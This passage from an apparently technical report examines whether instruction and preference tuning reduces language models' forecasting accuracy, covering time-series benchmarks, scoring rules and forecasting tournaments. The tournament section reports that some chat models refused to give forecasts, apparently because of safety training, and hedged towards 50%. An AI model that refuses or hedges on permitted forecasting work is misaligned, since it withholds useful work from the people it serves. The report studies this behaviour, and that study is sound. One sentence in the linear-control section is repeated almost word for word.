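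A more basic doubt is whether the input format suits both kinds of model. A bare string of digits is natural input for a base model, but a chat model is trained to respond to requests, and GPT-4 commented on the numbers when it was supposed to continue them. A question may in turn suit base models poorly. PromptCast, an earlier method, puts the history into a sentence and asks for the next values. GPT-3 and the largest LLaMA-2 model forecast much worse with PromptCast than with LLMTime, although PromptCast also lacks LLMTime's handling of digits and scale. A fair test of tuning would therefore try more than one way of obtaining the forecast.

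### Continuation and direct asking

Williams, Ashok and colleagues (2025), in *Context is Key*, tested several base and instruct models on forecasts that require reading a text as well as continuing a number series. Their benchmark has 71 tasks, most built on real data about subjects such as traffic, energy, unemployment and cash withdrawals. Each task includes a text, written by a person, with information that is missing from the numbers. In one task, according to the text, the building that houses a cash machine will be closed for eight days, so withdrawals should fall to zero. In another, a heatwave raises a city's electricity use to about five times the usual level for roughly three hours.

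Two methods produced the forecasts. The first, LLM Processes (LLMP), is similar to LLMTime. The prompt contains the text, then the history as a list of times and values, then the next time with its value left blank. The model fills in the value, the program adds it and the following time to the prompt, and the process repeats until the forecast is complete. In the second method, Direct Prompt, the model gives the whole forecast in one response. The prompt includes an instruction to take the text into account, the times to forecast, and the exact format of the answer. Software blocks any output that breaks the format. In both methods, 25 sampled forecasts make up the distribution.

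The score is a variant of the CRPS, and lower scores are better. When the text is relevant to particular time steps, such as the days of the closure, those steps get half the total weight. Forecasts that break a constraint stated in the text are penalized, and the result is divided by the typical range of the series so that tasks are comparable.

The table gives the average scores for four pairs of models, with the text and without it.

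| Model | Text included: base, continuation | Text included: instruct, continuation | Text included: instruct, direct | No text: base, continuation | No text: instruct, continuation | No text: instruct, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 0.236 | 0.539 | 0.286 | 0.311 | 0.378 | 0.470 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.311 | 0.483 | 0.461 | 0.345 | 0.503 | 0.602 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.262 | 0.264 | 0.523 | 0.306 | 0.383 | 0.712 |
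| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.910 | 1.974 | 0.290 | 0.732 | 1.020 | 0.421 |

When the text is included and both versions continue the series, tuning more than doubles the larger Llama model's error, from 0.236 to 0.539. Williams and colleagues note that this agrees with LLMTime. But when the researchers asked the same instruct model for the forecast directly, its error fell to 0.286, which removes about five sixths of the gap. *Tracing the Evidence Behind Zero-Shot Time-Series Forecasting* (2026), a classification of such methods, points out that prompting changes the task interface but not the model's parameters. The instruct model must therefore already have had most of the forecasting ability, and the continuation format did not bring it out.

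The Qwen model is an even more extreme case, with an error of 1.974 when it continued the series and 0.290 when asked directly. But its base version also did very badly at continuation, so the Qwen figures mainly show that continuation does not suit this model.

The other two pairs do not follow the same pattern. Direct asking barely helped the smaller Llama model, which remained well behind its base version. For Mixtral, tuning made almost no difference to continuation (0.262 against 0.264), and direct asking doubled the error. Under continuation alone, tuning appears to ruin the larger Llama model's forecasts but have no effect on Mixtral's, so testing one pair with one elicitation method provides little evidence about tuning in general.

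### The same series without the text

The right-hand half of the table comes closer to repeating LLMTime, because the models are given only the numbers. Here all four instruct models continue the series less accurately than their base versions. This includes Mixtral, the exception in the left-hand half, whose error rises by a quarter. The larger Llama model's error rises by about 22%, much less than in the left-hand half.

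On these tasks, without the text, the larger Llama chat model has a higher error when asked directly for a forecast (0.470) than when continuing the series (0.378). The smaller Llama model and Mixtral also do worse when asked directly, so chat models do not always forecast better in their own format. Adding the text reverses the result for the larger Llama model, cutting its error to 0.286 when asked directly and raising it to 0.539 when continuing the series. The base model, by contrast, makes good use of the text when continuing the series.

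A smaller loss remains that the choice between these two formats does not explain. On numbers alone, the larger Llama instruct model's best score is 0.378, against 0.311 for its base version (lower is better), a difference large enough to matter in practice. Chronos-Large, a model trained specifically on time series, scores 0.326 on the same tasks, which is slightly worse than the base model but better than the instruct model.

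### Rare but enormous misses

An average error can rise because every forecast gets a little worse or because a few go badly wrong. Williams and colleagues counted the forecasts that missed by more than about five times the range of the true values, and capped the score of each at 5 to keep them from dominating the average. With the text included, the larger Llama base model made no such forecasts in 355 test cases. Its instruct version made 18 when continuing the series and one when asked directly. When continuing the series, the smaller Llama base model made none and its instruct version made 12.

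These misses account for much of the apparent damage. In an average that weights all cases equally, the smaller Llama model scores 0.214 before tuning and 0.413 after it. If each of the 12 misses counted as 5, the instruct model averaged about 0.25 over its other 343 cases, so most of the gap comes from about 3% of the cases. The two versions also have almost the same average rank among all the methods tested (18.6 for both), which supports this explanation. The same calculation for the larger Llama model reduces its instruct score from 0.579 to about 0.34, still well above the base model's 0.191. Such misses also account for nearly all of Mixtral's loss on numbers alone, where the instruct version had three and the base version had none. Dropping only the instruct models' worst cases makes them look slightly better than they are, but this bias is too small to explain why so few cases account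 for so much of the gap.

Sharpened probabilities are a poor explanation for errors of this kind. They make a model's forecasts too narrow, but a model that was roughly right before will usually still be roughly right. A forecast that misses by five times the range of the series has gone wrong in some other way. Williams and colleagues suspect that the models misinterpret the text. This would fit the results for the larger Llama model, whose instruct version had 18 such misses with the text and one without. The smaller Llama model's results fit less well, at 12 with the text and nine without.

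Raising the temperature could widen narrow forecasts, but it would do little to correct a forecast that is far from the correct values. A user could catch many of these errors by comparing the output with the earlier numbers in the series, or avoid them by asking in a different format.

### Missing comparisons

Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, a tuned model, got the best score on the whole benchmark, 0.159, with Direct Prompt. This shows that a tuned model can be an excellent forecaster, but not that tuning helped, because the base version has no score. The researchers tried Direct Prompt on base models, including the 405-billion-parameter one, but these could not produce the required format even in 50 attempts, and instead wrote irrelevant text or reproduced forecasting datasets from memory. Continuation was impractical for both versions of the 405-billion-parameter model because it would have needed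 more than 24 high-end processors working in parallel.

The strong score also depends on the text. Without it, the 405-billion-parameter instruct model scored 0.473, much worse than the 0.345 that the 8-billion-parameter Llama base model scored by continuing the same numbers. Nobody tested the large model by continuation, so we can't tell whether tuning had weakened its ability to work with numbers or direct asking had failed to elicit that ability.

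The comparison between formats is incomplete because there are no scores for base models asked directly. Base models have scores only for continuation, while instruct models have scores for both methods. The Direct Prompt template shows the answer format only with placeholders. Adding a few worked forecasts might make it possible to score base models this way, as worked examples did for base models on exam questions.

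Unlike the other method, Direct Prompt explicitly tells the model to use the text and respect its constraints, and it uses a software filter to prevent stray output. Either feature might improve forecasts regardless of tuning. The benchmark's score does not distinguish forecasts that are too narrow from forecasts centred on the wrong value, and the researchers did not try to recalibrate any model. None of the three tests (this comparison, the LLaMA-2 comparison and the exam tests) separates the effect of preference tuning from that of the rest of post-training.

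These model pairs date from 2023 and 2024, and more recent work on number series has tended to take a tuned model as given. *Enhancing Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasting in Off-the-Shelf LLMs via Noise Injection* (2025) adds noise to a series before turning it into text for the model to continue. With GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, a tuned OpenAI model, this method beat every competing method on two datasets, and LLMTime was also competitive. Tuning evidently does not have to destroy the ability to continue numbers, but without a base version for comparison, the results don't show how much better an untuned model would have done.

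*WhatIf-Bench* (2026) directly prompts frontier language models for forecasts that depend on the future values of another variable, such as one that somebody intends to change. These models were the strongest in the test, and they beat specialised time-series models whether the other variable returned to values it had taken before or moved to new ones. As with Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, large tuned models forecast well when researchers ask them directly and the task involves more than extending a curve. Outsiders cannot check how much accuracy such models lost in tuning where the developers keep the base versions private. Open models still allow a comparison of base and tuned versions, which a test of Llama-3.1 makes on epidemic series that rise, peak and fall.

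## Llama-3.1 base and instruct models on epidemics that peak and fall

Cases in a new epidemic grow exponentially at first, then peak and fall. A forecaster who extends the early curve too far can be wrong by a factor of thousands. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) compares base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1, at two sizes, on time series with this shape.

The comparison is part of a wider study of about 30 chat models at the Forecasting Research Institute. On long-range forecasts of quantities, models with higher general capability tended to have a worse CRPS. On questions from *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026), a benchmark based on a computer strategy game, the rank correlation between capability and accuracy fell from 0.67 at the shortest range to −0.42 at the longest. Merrill and colleagues found similar long-range losses on measles, COVID-19,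 US house prices and hyperinflation. But all of these models had already been post-trained, and they differed in size, age and developer, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of tuning. The Llama experiment varies size and tuning directly.

### Four models and 200 series

The researchers generated 100 epidemics with a standard simulation in which people are susceptible, infected or recovered. Each population has at most a million people, and each infected person initially infects between 1.5 and 4 others. Between days 70 and 149, a public-health intervention cuts transmission by 30–70%. The researchers gave the models the first 60 days as bare numbers, and the models continued each series for another 210 days. As a control, they also generated 100 series that rise in a straight line throughout.

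The four models were the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. All four continued the same series from a plain prompt, as in LLMTime, at the same temperature and numerical precision. Each forecast consisted of ten sampled continuations of a series. The errors in the table are CRPS values, so lower is better.

| Series | Steps ahead | Size | Median error, base | Median error, instruct | Ratio of medians | Series where instruct error is at least ten times base error |
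|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic | 16 | 70B | 1,300 | 1,000 | 0.80 | 0% |
| | 16 | 405B | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1.01 | 0% |
| | 90 | 70B | 270 | 310 | 1.14 | 27% |
| | 90 | 405B | 550 | 9,400 | 17.0 | 51% |
| | 210 | 70B | 190 | 230 | 1.19 | 41% |
| | 210 | 405B | 680 | 23,000 | 33.9 | 63% |
| Linear | 210 | 70B | 5.29 | 6.39 | 1.21 | 0% |
| | 210 | 405B | 5.40 | 5.42 | 1.00 | 0% |

At 16 steps, tuning made little difference to the median error, and the smaller instruct model did slightly better than its base version. At 210 steps, the larger instruct model's median error was 34 times its base version's. Tuning hardly changed the smaller model's median error, but it raised the error at least tenfold on 41 of the 100 epidemics. The larger model also did worse without tuning, with a median error more than three times that of the smaller base model.

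Some of the epidemics may have been easy to forecast. With the simulation's fastest settings, new cases peak within a month of the disease arriving, so the 60 days of data given to the models already show cases falling. The models then have no growth to extend, which may be one reason why tuning barely reduced accuracy on so many series.

### Why the averages are astronomical

The larger instruct model's mean error at 210 steps is 3.9 × 10⁵⁴, and the larger base model's is 5.2 × 10¹⁹, although the populations are at most a million. The method doesn't limit how large the values in a continuation can grow, and a single series with an error of 3.9 × 10⁵⁶ would be enough to produce the instruct model's mean. Dropping the most extreme series at both ends still leaves an average of 3.6 × 10¹⁶.

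Medians avoid this problem because they don't depend on the size of the largest errors. Merrill and colleagues also used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between instruct and base error on each series by size, then compares the ranks of the increases with those of the decreases. A difference of 10⁵⁴ then counts only as the largest of 100. By this test, tuning significantly raised the error on epidemics at both sizes, and raised it more in the larger model. But the test doesn't show that the error rose on most series. At 70 billion parameters, the 41 series with tenfold errors probably hold most of the top ranks, whatever happened to the other 59.

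Each of these failures required at least two runaway continuations out of ten, because the researchers used the unbiased form of the CRPS. Suppose nine continuations match the outcome exactly and the tenth is a million too high. The average distance to the outcome is 100,000. Half the average distance between two different continuations is also 100,000, and the CRPS subtracts this from the first figure, so the score is zero.

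### Following the growth curve upwards

Merrill and colleagues propose that more capable models detect exponential growth more reliably and extend it more aggressively. Their evidence comes from the wider study, in which chat models gave five percentiles for each quantity. At long range, the more capable models lost the most accuracy on their 90th percentile, which followed the growth curve and was far above the outcome when growth stopped. Scores on the 10th percentile hardly varied with capability.

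This differs from the overconfidence in the exam tests, where tuned models put too much probability on one answer. In the strategy game and the measles data, the more capable models gave wider ranges, with most of the extra width at the top. If tuning has the same effect, raising the temperature might not help. But the researchers don't break down the Llama forecasts by percentile, so they haven't shown that tuning affects forecasts in the same way as greater capability.

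Ordinary sharpening could also produce the overshoot. Suppose a base model gives a 1% chance at each step that growth will end. After 210 steps, 12% of its continuations are still growing. If tuning multiplies the odds of continued growth by 7.39, as in the earlier "Yes" or "No" example, the chance that growth will end falls to 0.14% per step, and 75% of continuations are still growing after 210 steps. After 16 steps, 85% of the base model's continuations and 98% of the tuned model's are still growing, a much smaller gap, which fits the results. If sharpening is the cause, a higher temperature might remove much of the overshoot. All four models ran at a temperature of 0.8, so the experiment cannot distinguish the two explanations.

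Neither explanation accounts for the largest errors. The fastest epidemic in the simulation grows by 60% a day. At that rate, 100,000 daily cases would become about 10⁴⁸ after 210 days, which is a millionth of the larger instruct model's mean error. Some continuations must have grown faster than any curve in the data, or broken down into long strings of digits that the software read as single numbers.

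### How a yes-or-no question can miss the error

Most forecasting benchmarks for language models, including ForecastBench, use questions about whether something will happen and grade the answers with the Brier score. A forecast with a greatly exaggerated upper tail can score well on such questions.

Suppose an epidemic has 1,000 daily cases now and will have 100 in seven months. A cautious forecaster gives an 80% chance of 100 cases and a 20% chance of 2,000. A forecaster who follows the growth curve gives a 90% chance of 100 cases and a 10% chance of 1,000,000.

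| Forecaster | Brier score for "more than 1,000 cases?" | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.04 | 76 |
| Follows the growth curve | 0.01 | 9,999 |

The second forecaster has the better Brier score because 10% is closer to zero than 20%. The CRPS adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold. The cautious forecaster scores 0.04 at each threshold between 100 and 2,000, which comes to 76. The second forecaster scores 0.01 at each threshold up to a million, which comes to about 10,000.

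The wider study found this kind of reversal in practice. On yes-or-no questions about the strategy game, more capable models did better, with a correlation of 0.45. The question format did not explain this, because the result was similar when Merrill and colleagues calculated Brier scores from the same percentile forecasts that had done badly on the CRPS. On measles, they tried nine thresholds, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the actual outcomes, and more capable models did better at every one. All nine thresholds lie within the range of what usually happened, while the part of the forecasts that hurt the CRPS lies above it. For the Llama models, the researchers give only the CRPS, so it is unclear how much of the damage from tuning would show up on yes-or-no questions.

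The CRPS also depends on the scale of measurement. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, point out that on raw case counts it penalises overestimates of growth more than underestimates. By their formula, the penalty at 210 days for setting the daily growth rate 0.05 too high is about 36,000 times the penalty for setting it 0.05 too low. They recommend also scoring the logarithms of the counts, which measures relative error. In the example above, this reverses the ranking again, with the cautious forecaster scoring 0.12 and the other 0.09.

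Raw counts are the better measure for planning hospital beds, while logarithms are better for judging how well a model captures growth. The damage at 405 billion parameters would probably show on either scale, because forecasts that are wrong by many orders of magnitude are also bad in relative terms. It is harder to predict whether the smaller model's losses would show on both. Merrill and colleagues checked by taking the logarithm of the finished CRPS values, but this does not settle the matter, because Bosse and colleagues show that the logarithm of a proper score is not itself proper and can favour overconfident forecasters.

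### The linear control

On linear series, the larger instruct model forecast as well as its base version, and the smaller one did only about 20% worse than its own. At 210 steps, neither instruct model had an error ten times its base version's on any of these series. This rules out the simple explanation that tuned models can no longer continue a list of numbers from a plain prompt, since they can do so at least when the pattern is easy.

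This shows that tuned models can still continue a list of numbers from a plain prompt, at least when the pattern is easy, which rules out a general loss of that ability as an explanation.

The control cannot show that tuning changed how the models handle exponential growth in particular, because the same small mistake produces a much larger error on an exponential curve than on a straight line. If a model makes a straight line 10% too steep, its forecast of the rise is 10% too high. If growth is 20% per step and the model extends it at 22%, its forecast after 210 steps is about 32 times too high. A slight general tendency to overestimate trends could therefore cause huge errors on the epidemics while being barely noticeable on the linear series.

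The linear series also differ from the epidemics in two ways, since they neither curve upwards nor crash. In the wider study, Merrill and colleagues tested linear series that crash, and more capable models forecast those better. But they did not run the four Llama models on them, so the effect of tuning on forecasts of a crash without exponential growth is unknown. They also did not test exponential growth that continues. If the instruct models did better there, tuning would have shifted their forecasts towards continued growth, making them much less accurate only when growth ends.

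### Preference tuning or the rest of post-training

Merrill and colleagues label the gap between base and instruct models "RLHF" in their tables, but they say this is shorthand for everything Meta did after pretraining. Meta has not released the intermediate versions needed to separate the effects of the stages.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of the Llama 3 models, describes six rounds of post-training. In each round, Meta trained a reward model on human preferences and used it to pick the best of typically 10 to 30 sampled answers to each prompt. It then ran supervised fine-tuning on these answers and other data, followed by DPO. Meta also tried a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, but found that DPO needed less computing power and performed better. The instruct models therefore did not go through RLHF as usually defined, though human preferences shaped both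 the fine-tuning data and the DPO stage.

Parts of post-training other than preference tuning could have made the forecasts worse. About 21% of the supervised examples concerned reasoning and tools, and Meta filtered many of the mathematical solutions by whether they reached the correct answer. Such training might teach a model to find the rule behind a series and apply it exactly, which is a poor way to forecast an epidemic. This is speculation, but it would produce the same results even if raters' preferences had no effect. Meta describes its procedure mainly for the 405-billion-parameter model, so differences in post-training, and not size alone, might explain why tuning harmed that model more.

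The result is also limited because the researchers used raw continuation to obtain the forecasts, whereas people normally ask chat models a question. They chose continuation because base models do not reliably follow a chat format. In the tests by Williams and colleagues, asking directly removed most of the larger Llama instruct model's disadvantage when the prompt included relevant text. The researchers did not ask the instruct models directly in this experiment, so the 34-fold gap may overstate those models' disadvantage in ordinary use.

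Asking directly for a forecast does not fully remove the overshoot, since the chat models in the wider study gave percentiles on request and still extended growth curves too far. Saying in the prompt what the data represented sometimes helped. When the prompt named the country and start date of a COVID-19 series, the correlation between capability and accuracy rose from −0.49 to 0.39. Naming the country and period made no difference for hyperinflation, although the four models questioned separately identified the crisis in 46 of 48 cases. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform could stabilise Brazilian prices, but its forecast still followed the trend, with a median about seven million times too high.

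## Chat models in forecasting tournaments

Many forecasting questions, such as whether a strike will start before a certain date, have no series of past values for a model to continue. Forecasting tournaments ask such questions and score the entrants once the outcomes are known. A chat model answers by writing a number, so tournaments test stated probabilities, whereas the exam experiments mostly tested token probabilities.

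### GPT-4 against a human crowd

Metaculus is a forecasting website that combines its users' predictions into a crowd forecast. In *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities*, Schoenegger and Park (2023) entered GPT-4 in a three-month Metaculus tournament that began in July 2023 and attracted 843 participants. They analysed the 23 yes-or-no questions, on subjects such as a strike at the big US carmakers and an Indian moon landing.

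GPT-4 was prompted to act as a superforecaster, meaning a person with an exceptional forecasting record. It was told to give reasons for and against each estimate, compare the event with similar ones, and consider base rates. It also received the background information and resolution rules from Metaculus but could not look up news. It made one forecast per question and never revised it.

GPT-4's Brier score was 0.20. Forecasting 50% on every question would have scored 0.25, but with so few questions the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). The comparable score for the human crowd was 0.07, based on its median forecast at the end of the day on which GPT-4 made its own, before later news could help. The crowd still had advantages, because its median typically combined 37 people's forecasts and those people could read the news.

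Schoenegger and Park considered whether RLHF had pushed GPT-4's forecasts towards 50%. GPT-4's forecasts varied less than the crowd's, with standard deviations of about 21 and 29 percentage points respectively, calculated from the published figures. But the two sets of forecasts did not differ significantly in their spread around 50% (p = 0.47), and a test on 23 questions could have detected only a large difference.

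The bunching also does not explain the poor score. By a rough calculation from the same figures, moving every forecast half as far again from 50%, so that 60% became 65% and 20% became 5%, would not have improved GPT-4's Brier score, though it would have improved the crowd's. GPT-4's forecasts were already about as bold as their accuracy justified. Their main weakness was poor resolution. GPT-4 was on the correct side of 50% for 16 questions, against 22 for the crowd.

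### Five thousand questions from Manifold

A month later, the blogger dynomight (2023) published a larger test, *Are language models good at making predictions?*, which gave GPT-4 the text of 5,000 questions from Manifold, a prediction market where users write their own questions. The prompt again asked for a superforecaster's estimate and required a number even when GPT-4 could not answer.

GPT-4 often gave forecasts near 50%. Of the 24 example questions in the post, it gave 18 a probability between 40% and 60%, including 11 at exactly 50%. Some of these questions contained nothing to forecast. One was just the word "stonk", and another was called "test question". Others concerned the private plans of Manifold users. A forecast near 50% is reasonable when a question gives so little information.

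GPT-4 was overconfident on these questions, even though many of its forecasts were near 50%. Events that it gave a 20% chance happened about 35–40% of the time, and events that it gave an 80% chance happened about 60–75% of the time. Its calibration was good for sports questions and very bad for personal ones.

Several commenters on the post blamed tuning. One wrote that chat models are poorly calibrated, while base models are sometimes perfectly calibrated. Another, gwern, was discussing Schoenegger and Park's forecasts rather than the Manifold ones. Gwern pointed to OpenAI's exam plots and suggested that GPT-4 had been tuned to be "mealy-mouthed", with forecasts that peaked around 60%. Neither test included the base version of GPT-4, which could have confirmed this conjecture.

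A third commenter raised a good objection to the idea that a base model would obviously do better. If the model continues a news story many times, the share of continuations in which an event happens might be well calibrated. But when a base model writes "70%", it is predicting what a person would write, so it would copy people's badly calibrated numbers.

### Fourteen chat models and a forecasting system

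*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested 14 chat models on 914 yes-or-no questions from five forecasting sites. All the questions opened after 1 June 2023, so that the answers would not be in the models' training data. At first the models received no news. One prompt asked only for a probability, and another asked for reasons on both sides before the probability.

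Most of the models scored close to 0.25 or worse. The best, a late-2023 version of GPT-4, scored 0.208, against 0.149 for the human crowd. Only the GPT-4 and Claude 2 families beat 0.25 by a clear margin with both prompts. (The crowd's 0.149 here and 0.07 in the earlier tournament come from different questions, so they do not show that the crowd got worse.)

The worst scores came from confident errors, not excessive caution. The smallest Llama 2 chat model, for example, scored 0.353 when asked only for a number. Any model with a score above 0.25 would improve by moving all its forecasts halfway to 50%. The prompt also mattered a great deal. When the models gave reasons before their forecasts, the smallest model's score improved to 0.264, but the 13-billion-parameter version's worsened from 0.226 to 0.268.

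Some models refused to forecast and claimed not to know the answer. Halawi and colleagues suspected that this came from safety training, the part of post-training that teaches a model to decline risky requests. They chose among their reasoning prompts by counting refusals, and the best prompt still averaged 88 refusals. A refusal is easier to recognise as a product of post-training than a forecast of 50%, which could have many causes.

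The researchers then built a system around the models, which worked as follows.

1. A language model breaks the question into smaller ones and writes search queries for news published before the forecast date.
2. GPT-3.5 discards irrelevant articles and summarises the rest.
3. GPT-4 reads the 15 most relevant summaries, argues both sides, and checks its estimate for overconfidence and against base rates. It does this with three different prompts.
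4. A version of GPT-4 that the researchers had fine-tuned for forecasting makes three more forecasts.
5. The system combines all six with a trimmed mean, an average that reduces the influence of extreme values.

To fine-tune GPT-4, the researchers generated 73,632 forecasts with written reasoning on older questions. They kept 13,253 that had beaten the crowd and trained on the most recent 6,000. This supervised fine-tuning uses outcomes to select the examples, so it differs from tuning on raters' preferences.

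The full system scored 0.179. It scored 0.186 without the fine-tuned model and 0.206 without either the fine-tuned model or the news. News accounted for about three quarters of the improvement from 0.206 to 0.179. An untuned model might also have forecast badly without news, so a poor score from a chat model without access to recent news is weak evidence that tuning harms accuracy.

Halawi and colleagues use "base GPT-4" to mean OpenAI's chat model without their fine-tuning. Neither their comparison of 14 models nor the two earlier tests included a true base model.

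### Hedging in the system's forecasts

The system was well calibrated overall, and standard recalibration methods did not improve it. Its remaining error came mostly from underconfidence near 0% and 100%. It rarely gave very low probabilities, even when the crowd was almost certain an event would not happen. On earlier questions where the crowd was unsure (forecasts between 30% and 70%), the system did better, scoring 0.199 against the crowd's 0.246. On the final test questions of this kind, its lead shrank to 0.238 against 0.240.

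Halawi and colleagues hypothesise that safety training taught the model to hedge. They report that when the crowd was within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, the system had higher accuracy but a Brier score 0.04 worse. Hedging would produce this pattern, because a forecast of 20% for something that doesn't happen is on the correct side of 50% but gets a worse Brier score than a forecast of 3%.

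The result shows that the system hedged, but several parts of the system could have caused this. If five forecasts are 3% and one is 40%, even a trimmed mean may be above 3%. To prevent overconfidence, the researchers also excluded any forecast more than 15 points from the crowd's when they chose the fine-tuning examples. The search may also have missed the article that made the crowd confident. To test whether safety training caused the hedging, the researchers would have needed to run a model without it in the same system.

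### Newer models with access to news

Later chat models are much better forecasters, and they tend to err in the opposite direction. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, tested 12 of them on 464 Metaculus questions from the second half of 2024. Each model received summaries of up to 30 news articles and made five forecasts, which Lu combined. On the main set of 334 questions, OpenAI's o3 had the best Brier score, 0.135. GPT-4o scored 0.188, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 0.274.

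Lu concludes that human experts were still far ahead, with a score of 0.0225. However, 0.0225 is the experts' median score across questions, while o3's score is an average. The experts' average was 0.157, slightly worse than o3's. The experts answered only 157 of the 334 questions, and those may have been harder or easier than the rest, so the averages don't show that o3 was better.

Most of the models were overconfident, especially about events to which they gave high probabilities. Qwen3-32B, an open model, gave near-certain forecasts for events that happened about half the time. GPT-4.1 was well calibrated up to about 70% and much too confident above that. The o3 models were better calibrated. All 12 models had gone through post-training, so post-training does not always make a model's stated forecasts underconfident.

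Lu also tried a prompt that asked for a film-style script in which two well-known forecasters, Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock, discuss the event on the day the question resolved. Accuracy fell for almost every model, and o3's score worsened from 0.135 to 0.199. Two versions of Claude Sonnet became extremely underconfident, giving about 50% to events that happened about 80% of the time. The models and news articles were the same for both prompts, so the wording of a prompt can produce a strong bias towards 50% without any change in training.

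### Bots against professionals

Metaculus has run tournaments for forecasting bots since 2024. It pays people with strong forecasting records, called Pro Forecasters, to answer some of the same questions. This comparison is fairer than Lu's because the bots and the people forecast identical questions before anyone knows the answers.

Metaculus combines the best bots into one team and the Pros into another, then compares them with a measure based on the log score. Zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative number means the Pros did better. The table combines the results in *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's own studies, with those of the spring 2026 tournament.

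| Tournament | Bot team's score against the Pros | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| January–April 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

For the first year, the bots showed no clear progress against the Pros. By spring 2026 the gap had almost closed, and on 99 shared questions Metaculus no longer found a statistically significant difference between the teams. Nine of the ten Pros still finished above every individual bot.

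Timidity alone does not explain the bots' early losses. According to *Can AI outpredict humans?*, the bot team gave probabilities of 70–75% on its five worst questions in the first tournament. The Pros gave much lower probabilities, and none of the events happened, so bolder forecasts from the bots would have made these errors worse.

The bots combine models with other components, so their results are weak evidence about the effect of any one stage of a model's training. GreeneiBot2, which won the spring tournament, gathers news from several search services and combines repeated forecasts. Metaculus also runs a range of chat models with a single standard prompt and a news service, and in spring 2026 none of these simpler bots reached the top ten. The review found that in autumn 2025 the five best elaborate bots beat simple bots by 5 to 11 points per question, which it equates to about nine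 months of progress in the underlying models. Differences of that size could easily hide a modest loss of accuracy from tuning.

### The first AI win in the Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal forecasting competition open to people and bots. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI system won it for the first time on 5 September 2026, and that others came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang estimates that he built the winning bot in less than 150 hours. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* also reports that AI systems took the top two places.

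The win does not prove that AI systems are better than the best human forecasters, because the people who enter the Cup are not necessarily the best in the world and its questions resolve within about four months. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) likens Cup results to exhibition matches, even though its author has reason to favor the bots, since he works with Preseen, a company that enters them.

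The Cup also rewards entrants for answering many questions and keeping their forecasts up to date, which is easier for a bot than for a person. In the summer 2025 Cup, a simple bot built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came 37th of 551 entrants, but only 37th among the 51 who forecast on more than three quarters of the questions.

Still, systems built on tuned models can now compete with very good human forecasters. Part of their success comes from the search and averaging added to the models, but Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* puts ordinary chat models only about six months behind the specialised systems. Any accuracy lost to tuning therefore does not prevent strong forecasting, but the size of the loss is unknown because nobody has entered the same system with an equally capable base model in place of the tuned one.

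### Extreme token probabilities and timid forecasts

In the exam experiments, tuning made token probabilities too extreme, yet some early chat models wrote forecasts that were too close to 50%. Both can be true because a model can assign a very high token probability to writing "50%".

The tuning formula from earlier in the report shows how this could happen. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and a base model answers "50%", "70%" or "90%" in the proportions below. If raters like cautious answers, so that "50%" earns a reward 2β higher than each of the others, tuning multiplies the odds of "50%" against either alternative by 7.39.

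| Forecast the model writes | Probability before tuning | Probability after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| "50%" | 30% | 76% |
| "70%" | 40% | 14% |
| "90%" | 30% | 10% |
| **Average forecast** | **70%** | **57%** |

The token probabilities have become more extreme, with the most likely answer now at 76% instead of 40%, but the average forecast has moved closer to 50%. If raters had instead favored "90%" as strongly, the average forecast would have risen to 83%. Raters' preferences therefore determine whether the stated forecast ends up too close to 50% or too far from it.

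This example shows that preference tuning could cause hedging, but other causes would look much the same in a tournament:

- **Missing information.** A model that knows little about an event should avoid extreme forecasts. Ignorance does not always justify 50%, though. Most Metaculus questions resolve "No", so an uninformed forecaster should usually give a lower number.
- **Imitation of people.** Human writers round their probabilities and often use "50%" to mean that they have no idea. A base model would learn this habit from its training text before any tuning.
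- **The prompt and the system.** Lu's script prompt produced timid forecasts from models that were otherwise overconfident, and averaging several forecasts can have a similar effect.

The tournament data can separate some of these causes. Halawi and colleagues tested the value of news by removing it, and found that a lack of news explained much of the poor performance of chat models working alone. It probably does not explain all of the hedging, because even with news, their system improved more slowly than the crowd as questions neared resolution and the evidence became more decisive. Lu's comparison of two prompts shows that the way a model is asked for a forecast can change the direction of its error, even when its training stays the same.

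None of these tests can separate the effects of preference tuning from habits the model learned in pretraining. They also did not compare token probabilities with stated forecasts on the same questions, although a commenter on dynomight's post asked why it left out GPT-4's probabilities for "yes" and "no". A direct test would give a base model and its chat version the same questions and news, with a few worked forecasts so the base model could follow the format, and record both token probabilities and stated forecasts. If only the chat version's stated forecasts moved towards 50%, post-training would be the likely cause. If both versions hedged equally, the habit probably came from the pretraining text or the prompt.

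## What ForecastBench can show about tuning

By August 2026 ForecastBench had scored more than 500 entries on questions about real events, nearly all of which were language models or systems built on them. Its published records don't identify any base model that was entered alongside its own chat version, but they do put some limits on how much tuning can have harmed forecast accuracy.

### Questions, forecasters and prompts

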